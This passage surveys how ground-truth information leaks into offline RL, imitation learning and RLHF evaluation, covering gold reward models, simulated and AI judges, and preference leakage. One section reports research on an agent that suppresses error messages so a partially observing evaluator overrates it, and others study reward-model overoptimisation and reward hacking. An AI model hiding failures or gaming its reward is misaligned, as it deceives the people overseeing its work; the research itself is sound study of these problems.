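The budget curves assume that trying a policy reveals its true quality. In fact one attempt, or episode, gives one noisy return, and a user may need many episodes to tell two policies apart. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count these episodes. They also distinguish four problems that researchers had been calling offline reinforcement learning:

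- In the zero-shot setting, the user trains one policy and deploys it without any test.
- With selection before deployment, the user trains several policies, tests them for a limited number of episodes and deploys the best.
- With selection after deployment, the user deploys one policy straight away and switches to others depending on the results.
- In offline-to-online learning, the user deploys one policy and keeps training it on new experience.

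Jackson and colleagues judge that many papers presented as offline learning in effect use selection before deployment, with no limit on the number of test episodes. Many also use different hyperparameters, or different search ranges, for every task. They therefore define a method as an algorithm together with one range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same on all datasets.

Their procedure first trains 20 policies with settings drawn from those ranges and records the returns of many episodes for each. It then simulates a user who has eight of the 20 and doesn't know which is best. The user chooses which policy to test in each episode with a bandit algorithm, which favours policies that have done well so far but gives extra weight to those tried least. After each episode, the procedure records the true average return of the policy the user would now deploy. Averaging over 500 simulations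 gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes. Because the curve shows the true average and not the possibly lucky score that led to the policy's selection, it contains little selection noise. The selection advantage remains, but readers can see how many test episodes it required.

Ten earlier algorithms went through this procedure on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC, which combines learned value estimates with a penalty for straying from the data, was the best on five datasets at one or more budgets. IQL, which avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the data, was the best on four at one or more budgets. Outside locomotion tasks, three model-based algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning at any budget. The papers that introduced them tested them only on locomotion, so their designs and settings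 may be specialised to it.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. Among the ReBRAC policies for one task, Jackson and colleagues found a group, which they call distractors, with a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose four of a user's eight policies always score 80, and the other four each score 100 in 40% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 64. A user who picks at random can expect 72. A user who tries each policy once and keeps the highest scorer will pick one of the erratic policies 87% of the time, and can expect only 66. Further episodes correct the mistake.

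### A rule copied from the target environment

The model-based algorithms also received information that is not reflected in any episode count. These algorithms use the recorded data to build a simulator and train the policy inside it. The simulator needs a rule for when an episode ends, such as when a walking robot has fallen over. Jackson and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they copied this rule from the target environment's code, as earlier researchers had, to keep their results comparable. They call it unrealistic to assume access to the rule and encourage others to drop the assumption.

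The copied rule reaches the policy through the training signal, so careful accounting of test episodes can't reveal it. For a walking robot the harm may be small, since an engineer could probably write a decent rule for detecting a fall by hand. In a less familiar task, knowing exactly which states count as failure could help a lot. Nobody measured how much the rule helped in this comparison.

The procedure also doesn't count the evaluations used to invent a method. Jackson and colleagues combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets. But they had chosen ReBRAC and IQL as the strongest starting points by their scores on those same nine datasets. A test on new tasks would show how much of the improvement depends on that selection.

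Large-scale tuning remains common, partly because it is a reasonable way to learn what an algorithm can do at its best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with about 200 configurations for most pairings. Each policy was scored over 100 episodes, so finding the best configuration for one algorithm on one dataset took some 20,000 episodes, which few users of offline learning could repeat. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, though the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Behavioural cloning, which often comes near the bottom of published comparisons, rose to about the middle on those tasks. Its strength therefore isn't confined to small tuning budgets, and some of its earlier low rankings may reflect how little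 researchers tuned it.

### Choosing without running anything

For users who can't run even one test episode, the standard tool is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a policy's return from the recorded data alone. It repeatedly fits a function Q(s, a) to the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

over the recorded steps, where π is the policy under evaluation and s′ is the state that followed. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy chooses actions that rarely appear in the record. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) describes a practical use, in which FQE picks the checkpoint for a navigating robot because tests on the real machine are expensive. A simpler choice is to reuse the critic from training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on when to hold buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced, ranks policies by the average value the critic gives them. Those values turned out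 too low, which does no harm to the ranking if they are too low by similar amounts.

But FQE has hyperparameters of its own. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the main earlier work on choosing policies this way tuned FQE itself by running policies in the environment. Their alternative, TOReL, trains several models of the environment on the recorded data. It first tunes these models to reduce the sum of their prediction error and their disagreement with one another, while keeping the two about equal. It then picks the policy hyperparameters that give the highest predicted return in the models. Fellows and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of Jackson and colleagues' bandit, without any test episodes. The method depends on the models being accurate in states that the new policy will visit, but the recorded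 data allow a check only in states that earlier policies visited. Disagreement between the models gives some warning of errors elsewhere, though models trained on the same data can also agree and be wrong.

Imitation learning has no recorded rewards, so FQE can't be used and many practitioners use action error instead, which can be a poor measure of how well a policy performs. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) disturbed a trained robot policy in two ways that changed its action error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered its success rate by 4 percentage points, while larger ones at critical moments, such as lining up the lid of a box, lowered it by 40 points.

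RACE scores checkpoints against a set of successful demonstrations kept out of training. At each step t it compares the policy's action with the demonstrated one and gives a score pₜ between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the difference is no larger than the usual variation between demonstrations in similar states. The scores are then multiplied together as the demonstration proceeds, and the checkpoint's result is the average of the running product:

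Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ pₜ, score = (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ.

An early mistake therefore lowers the score more than a late one. In a task of 100 steps where every other pₜ is 1, a single pₜ of 0.5 gives a score of 0.545 at step 10 and 0.945 at step 90, whereas a plain average would be 0.995 in both cases. The rationale is that a robot that has gone wrong early will probably never reach the later states in the demonstration, so its predictions there are not very informative.

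On eight simulated two-handed tasks, Kim and colleagues compared each measure's ranking of 12 checkpoints with the ranking by actual success. The average rank correlation was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for the training loss on held-out demonstrations and −0.22 for action error, so choosing by action error tended to favour the worse checkpoints. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of training runs and among its top five in 95%. It also did better than the alternatives in 1,800 trials on real robots.

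For these results, Kim and colleagues tuned RACE's settings to each task, including how many similar states to compare. Averaged over three sources of reference trajectories, the correlation was 0.80 with task-specific settings and 0.69 with one shared set. The best other measure averaged 0.48, well below both. But directly checking which settings rank checkpoints well requires running the checkpoints to see which succeed, so a user who wants to avoid those runs should expect a correlation closer to 0.69.

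## Preference learning with simulated judges

Like imitation learning, RLHF is meant for tasks without a reward function, but researchers often develop it on tasks that have one, because human comparisons are expensive to collect. A simulated judge, a program that picks whichever of two outputs earned more reward, then replaces the person. This puts the ground truth into the training signal, and the same reward function usually scores the trained policy afterwards.

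### Human and synthetic labels

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared human and simulated judges on the same tasks. A judge saw two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model r̂ learned from these choices by assuming that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

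P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / [exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)],

where Σ r̂₁ is the total predicted reward in clip 1. Clips of the agent's latest behaviour went to the judge throughout training. Most of the human judges were contractors with a task description of one or two sentences. The synthetic judge always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human answers typically ranged from half as efficient as the perfect synthetic answers to equally efficient. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

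The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer synthetic ones. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained on the true score. Each human result came from a single run, whereas the synthetic results were averages of three or five, so the differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

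A simulated judge therefore seems a fair substitute where a person can easily see which clip is better. Christiano and colleagues also used one to test their design. They changed six features of the method one at a time, retrained with synthetic labels and measured the true reward. The settings of the reinforcement learning algorithms came mostly from earlier work on tasks with known rewards. The researchers then used the same settings to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of feedback. They had no reward function for backflips, so this is some evidence that the settings carried over, though they gave the feedback themselves and could assess the result only by watching it.

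Christiano and colleagues also removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls over, which the offline algorithms had copied from the target environment. They replaced it with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

Simulated judges remained popular because they are convenient. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses the game's true score because it allows objective evaluation and because experiments with synthetic preferences run faster.

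### Scripted flaws

A judge that never errs is an unrealistic substitute for a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark of simulated teachers with deliberate flaws. Their basic teacher prefers segment i to segment j with probability

P(i ≻ j) = exp(β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rᵢₜ) / [exp(β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rᵢₜ) + exp(β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rⱼₜ)],

where rᵢₜ is the true reward at step t of segment i and H is the number of steps in a segment. The constant β sets how consistent the teacher is, and γ sets how much weight early steps get. Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time:

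| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always picks the segment with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often errs when the segments are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of each segment |
| Mistake | 10% error rate | Reverses one answer in ten at random |
| Skip | Minimum reward | Gives no answer if both segments earn too little |
| Equal | Minimum difference | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |

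The stochastic teacher picks the better segment 73% of the time when the difference in reward is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5. The mistake teacher is wrong equally often, however obvious the answer is. The myopic teacher gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. The thresholds for skipping a comparison and for calling a tie are each a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length, so they rise as the agent improves.

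Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an update of Christiano and colleagues' method, and PEBBLE reuses old experience by relabelling it whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels, including when the teacher skipped questions or declared ties. Both often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, which give wrong answers. The losses varied, and Lee and colleagues plot them by task but give no overall figure.

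On the harder walking task, the teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties were more useful than the oracle, probably because forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments teaches the reward model a difference that hardly matters. Lee and colleagues also trained the reward model on softened labels, which amounts to assuming that one answer in ten is random, but this barely helped with the mistake teacher.

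The flawed teachers make the training signal more realistic, but development still uses the ground truth. Lee and colleagues tuned all hyperparameters separately for each task, presumably by true return, which a user with only a human teacher couldn't measure.

The scripted flaws also leave out an important kind of human error, since none of the teachers can be fooled by behaviour that only looks good. Each teacher starts from the true reward of everything that happened and then distorts it. Much of the distortion averages out over many comparisons, because the mistake teacher is still right nine times out of ten. The myopic teacher's bias doesn't average out, but an agent can't easily exploit it without knowing where the segments will be cut.

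### Judges who see only part of what happened

People can be fooled in this way. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in which human evaluators misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. They themselves analyze cases where evaluators don't see everything the agent does, such as when an assistant runs commands in the background and the user sees only a log.

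In their model, the evaluator sees observations O(s) when the sequence of events s takes place, and forms a belief B about what may have happened. The evaluator then judges s by the return that seems likely,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where G is the true return and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that might have occurred. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons and observations that depend only on what happened, it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the policy to maximise that.

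Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a success is worth 5. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the user will have trouble finding the cause. Installing with normal logging is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

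An evaluator who sees no message about the installation can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install anything, and not trying is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, the empty log seems to be worth −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so training favours it. Training would favour normal logging only if the evaluator thought an empty log was at least 80% likely to conceal a failure. More comparisons would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

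This is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than an optimal one because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, in which a policy lowers its true return to make the evaluator underestimate it less. For example, an agent might produce a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation succeeded. They prove that, if observations are deterministic, a policy that maximises apparent return but not true return must show at least one of these faults relative to an optimal policy that doesn't maximise apparent return.

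Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings across two small installation tasks. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in every setting. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the optimal policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Even knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly may not be enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, researchers can't infer from the comparisons how much the evaluator cares about the difference.

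The correction used a new kind of privileged information, the evaluator's exact beliefs, which the experimenters knew because they had written them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such corrections and acknowledges that nobody can model human beliefs precisely in practice. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that exact beliefs would determine that return completely.

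### Gold reward models

No reward function exists for a helpful answer to an arbitrary question, so a simulated judge for language models has to be made. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model for this purpose:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from earlier OpenAI work on human preferences and treated its scores as the ground truth. They called it the gold model.
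2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score as well.

Gold models are usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates a real situation in which human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture fully.

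Gao and colleagues optimised answers in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

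R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β has nothing to do with the consistency of the scripted teachers. The score rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. They proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

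| Samples n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, roughly in proportion to d, even after the gold score starts to fall. Without the gold score, a researcher could not tell that 147 samples are better than 22,000.

How much this knowledge is worth depends on how badly a user would otherwise guess. Near the peak d*, the formula can be rewritten as

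R(d*) − R(d) = β(d − d*)²,

so small errors cost very little. In this example, any n from about 25 to 1,400 gives at least 94% of the best score. A user with a rough idea of the right range loses almost nothing, while one who keeps sampling for as long as the proxy improves can lose everything.

For reinforcement learning, the curve is R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL divergence penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their hyperparameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

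The constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies overoptimise less. Developers could therefore fit curves on small models and predict the peak for a larger one, much as users of imitation learning can reuse settings from another task. The fit still requires gold scores, and people's real preferences may produce a different curve. Gao and colleagues note that the gold model and its proxies may make correlated errors, and that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want. A gold model therefore can't reproduce the mistakes of Lang and colleagues' evaluator unless someone deliberately withholds information from it.

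A team with human judges can reduce overoptimisation by collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming the constants stay the same across rounds and the distances are additive. The team needs people who can judge the new outputs, but it doesn't need a gold score.

### Stopping where the gold score peaks

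Several methods for preventing overoptimisation use the true score to decide how much optimisation to allow. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue conversations using two proxy rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for having the same intent. They used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as the ground truth.

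They first trained the model to maximise each proxy alone and plotted the ground truth against the proxy's value. The ground truth rose and then fell, and they called the proxy's value at the peak the proxy point. Because the two proxies were correlated, the researchers also fitted a surface to the combined data and took its highest point. They then trained new models, constraining each proxy to reach its proxy point without going much beyond it.

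Two versions of this method beat ordinary RLHF. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the exact location of the peak mattered. For a fair comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues chose the baselines' settings from ten initial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. This gave the methods equal access to the ground truth, but it doesn't show how any of them would perform without that access. A faster version found the targets within a single run by querying the ground truth during training.

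Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every approach they consider needs some access to the true objective, and suggest that well-funded developers could occasionally pause training to collect human judgments. This makes the method usable, though expensive, for training an ordinary chatbot, but not for training a model to do work that people can't assess.

Later work used the gold score in similar ways. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) included the constrained method as a baseline, found where the gold model's score peaked in several runs, and used the most cautious value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best amount of optimisation the hacking threshold. They argue that, under certain conditions, the true score either moves in one direction as optimisation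 increases or reverses exactly once, which makes the threshold easy to search for. But their search algorithm, HedgeTune, takes both true and proxy scores as input.

### Looking for the peak without the gold score

A user without a gold score needs another sign that optimisation has gone too far. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for one inside the reward model, which they train to compress each answer into an internal representation that keeps mainly what predicts human preference. As the language model is trained, they measure how far its answers lie from the original model's answers in this space, relative to the spread of the original answers.

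An answer counts as an outlier if an original answer would have less than a 1% chance of having a distance that large. Developers can use the share of outliers as a warning signal and stop training when it rises. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers.

Computing this signal takes no ground truth, but to check it, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify which answers exploited the reward model. Someone facing outputs that no available judge can assess would have to trust that the pattern still holds. Distance from the original model also doesn't always mean poor quality, since a policy that found a much better way of answering might look like an outlier too.

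Simpler internal signals can be much worse. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping RLHF jobs on a shared computing platform. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the jobs that were exploiting their reward model and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same stage in both. A rule that used an outside evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were exploiting their reward model. But that kind of evaluation isn't available when nobody can check the work.

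Theory can suggest a limit in advance. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation should bring no further gain. A user knows both numbers without seeing a gold score. But the formula gives only a rate of growth and leaves out constant factors, so it can't fix an exact stopping point. The experiments that support it used a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

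Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ask when best-of-n has a peak at all. They rank a model's possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and write Q(u) for the average true quality at each rank. The expected quality of the best of N answers is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

As N grows, the integral depends on a smaller and smaller group of top-ranked answers. With 64 samples, half the weight lies above roughly the 99th percentile. Quality, V, can fall as N grows only if Q, which relates proxy rank to quality, falls somewhere. V can have no more turning points than Q, so it can turn more than once only if Q does.

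Whether true quality falls at the highest proxy scores depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, quality keeps improving as the score rises. If they have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are fairly common, quality eventually returns to the average of a randomly chosen answer, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a large error than from a good answer. Normally distributed errors can also make quality fall if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

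Gui and colleagues tested a variety of learned reward models on existing sets of answers from several domains. They found that such declines were rare and that all of them occurred in code generation. In a separate experiment on 500 mathematics problems, one reward model scored answers without access to the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. When the questions were included, there was no statistically clear decline. On an easier set of problems, however, withholding the questions caused no clear decline.

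Gui and colleagues turn their analysis into a test that sets a cap on N. They use half of the labelled data to estimate quality among the top-ranked answers and choose a cap, then check the cap on the other half. The check removes selection noise, but the selection advantage remains because the method still needs correct labels to choose the cap. They contrast their test with Best-of-Tails, another group's method that examines only the distribution of proxy scores and needs no labels. That distribution alone isn't enough to determine whether the highest scores go to the best answers.

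Even a team with some labels can't safely extrapolate from a small test to larger numbers of samples. If the proxy is wrong only about the top 0.1% of answers, the error can change the expected quality by at most 1% of its possible range with 10 samples, but by up to 63% with 1,000. A curve that is still rising at the end of a small test may start falling soon afterwards.

Frequent checks during training avoid this extrapolation but require many judgments. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) monitored 10% of training samples with a gold score. At 512 samples per step for 600 steps, that comes to about 31,000 gold scores for one run. A gold model can easily supply that many, but a group of human experts would struggle to.

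### A benchmark without a true reward

BASALT is a set of Minecraft tasks judged by people. Neither the researchers nor the agent has a reward function, and each task is described in words, such as finding a cave. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) contrasts this with a sister contest, MineRL Diamond, which has known reward functions and limits how much the agents may practise. BASALT focuses on solving the task with as little human feedback as possible.

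With no true score to look up, entrants who want to compare two settings have to watch the agents or ask other people to do so. Anyone who later applies the method to a task without a reward function can choose settings the same way, so they can repeat any advantage this selection gives. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and evaluations, argues that human feedback is essential for identifying the task in BASALT but not in most earlier benchmarks.

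BASALT still assumes that people can recognise success. Its tasks, such as finding a cave, are hard to specify but easy for a person to judge. The benchmark doesn't test what happens when judges lack information or can't understand the work.

The first BASALT competition, in 2021, let teams use any approach. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different methods but performed about equally well overall, with strengths on different tasks. The 2022 competition concentrated on fine-tuning large pretrained models. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the organisers combined human judgments into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games. This ranking shows which entries did better than others but not how close the best one came to completing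 the task.

The 2021 contest attracted fewer participants and submissions than its sister contest, MineRL Diamond. This may be partly because participants had to judge every experiment by eye, whereas MineRL Diamond provided an automatic score.

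## Preference data written by a stronger model

To save the cost of human comparisons, language model developers often have a more capable model compare the answers instead. The gold reward models in the previous section played a similar role in experiments, but here the labels train models that people use.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a popular dataset of this kind:

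1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4, and had each one write an answer.
3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and gave each a score from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with reasons.
4. The scores yielded about 340,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

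They then trained a reward model on these pairs, mixed with some human comparisons, and used it to train a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. The chatbot's average win rate against two older OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 again as the judge. On benchmarks with answer keys, its average score rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the student on the pairs themselves. It minimises

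−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt x, π is the student, π₀ is the student before this training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the student makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scores several answers to each prompt, and DPO trains the student to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

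GPT-4's labels match people's about as often as people's labels match one another's. When Cui and colleagues had three annotators mark 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss, GPT-4 matched an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 also gave the finished chatbot an average win rate of 67.3%, close to the 64.3% from people. But GPT-4's figure was 15 points higher than people's on one set of prompts and 11 points lower on another, and these differences partly offset each other in the average.

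### Simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses strong models to simulate human preference labels, so that researchers can develop preference-learning methods cheaply and then retrain the best ones on human labels. Its simulator has 13 annotators, made by varying the underlying model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt. During training, it also reverses a quarter of the labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. The simulator costs about a fiftieth as much as crowdworkers.

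The researchers checked the simulator against people in several ways. Without the random reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The researchers also trained and judged the same methods twice, once with simulated preferences and once with human ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.94 when they excluded existing models such as GPT-4, which they hadn't trained and which are easy to rank, but that left only about half a dozen methods.

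Training on human labels led to overoptimisation of the reward model, and the random reversals let the simulator reproduce this. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which are much more consistent, did not reproduce it. A researcher who relied on them would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer than it can.

The more realistic simulator also produced worse labels for training. Human judges preferred the starting model to a reference model 44% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 43% with the noisy simulated labels, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% with human labels. So a labeller that predicts which method will work with human labellers isn't necessarily a good source of labels for training a product.

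AlpacaFarm is a fair way to develop methods for tasks that people can judge, since its users can repeat the final training with real annotators. Dubois and colleagues could check the simulator only because crowdworkers could compare the answers, and even then they kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time. Nobody could check the simulator this way on answers that people can't assess.

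### Teacher and critic

A company that trains small models on a large model's preferences can repeat the gain with each new small model, because it still has the large one. The developer of the most capable model can't, because no stronger labeller exists. From that developer's standpoint, a stronger labeller's extra ability is privileged information that enters through the training signal. If GPT-4 prefers one answer because it detects an error in the other that the student would have missed, the label transfers some of GPT-4's knowledge to the student.

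The stronger model's ability can also reach the student through demonstrations, the example answers that a student usually imitates before it learns from preferences. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) separately varies the model that writes the demonstrations, called the teacher, and the model that compares answers, called the critic.

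The prompts came from ShareGPT, a dataset of about 46,000 single-turn instructions with answers by GPT-3.5. In the feedback condition, a student first imitated the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. DPO then trained it on the other 90%, using pairs of one teacher answer and one student answer. In the comparison condition, the student imitated answers to all the prompts and received no feedback. The final score was the share of 805 instructions on which an evaluator preferred the student's answer to an older OpenAI model's. The evaluator was always the same model as the critic, either GPT-4 or Claude.

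Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback helped almost entirely because the critic was stronger than the teacher. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for every base model except Llama 7B, which gained much less. Mistral 7B gained 14.4 points. But students that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, its feedback added little or nothing to imitation alone, and the results with Claude were similar.

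They suggest that a weak student produces too few good answers for the critic to choose from. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from correct preferences between the student's own actions. A shortage of good answers can't be the whole explanation, because every pair in the real experiments included an answer from the teacher.

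Another experiment suggests that the base model matters more than the source of the answers it learns from. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on comparisons involving its own answers, and 68.5% when the answers came from Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Using Mistral's answers instead of Llama's therefore raised each model's win rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

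These results show that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback could equally have come from better demonstrations. Every successful condition used a stronger model at some stage, so the results don't show what a student could gain without one.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

Using one model for several roles can also distort the final score. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the model that judges a student is related to the model that wrote its training data. The student may pick up the writer's style, and the judge may reward that style whether or not the answers are good. The paper considers three kinds of relation between writer and judge: the two are the same model, one descends from the other through training, or both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

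They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the students against one another. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the preference leakage score for models i and j is the average of

[WR(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) and [WR(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i),

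where A(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 60% of comparisons. Each student then gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other judge, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. The highest single result was 37.1%, for the Qwen students on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. The averages for GPT-4o and Llama were −0.1% and 1.7%. These low averages don't prove that the two judges were fair, because the score measures only differences between judges and will be close to zero if both favour the same style.

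The bias fell as the relation became more distant. These are the averages for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between the writer and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
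| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The smallest students showed the most bias, possibly because they learn mainly surface features such as formatting. The bias was worse on subjective questions, including writing tasks, than on mathematics. It also grew with the share of training data that the related model had written, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for about half of the bias.

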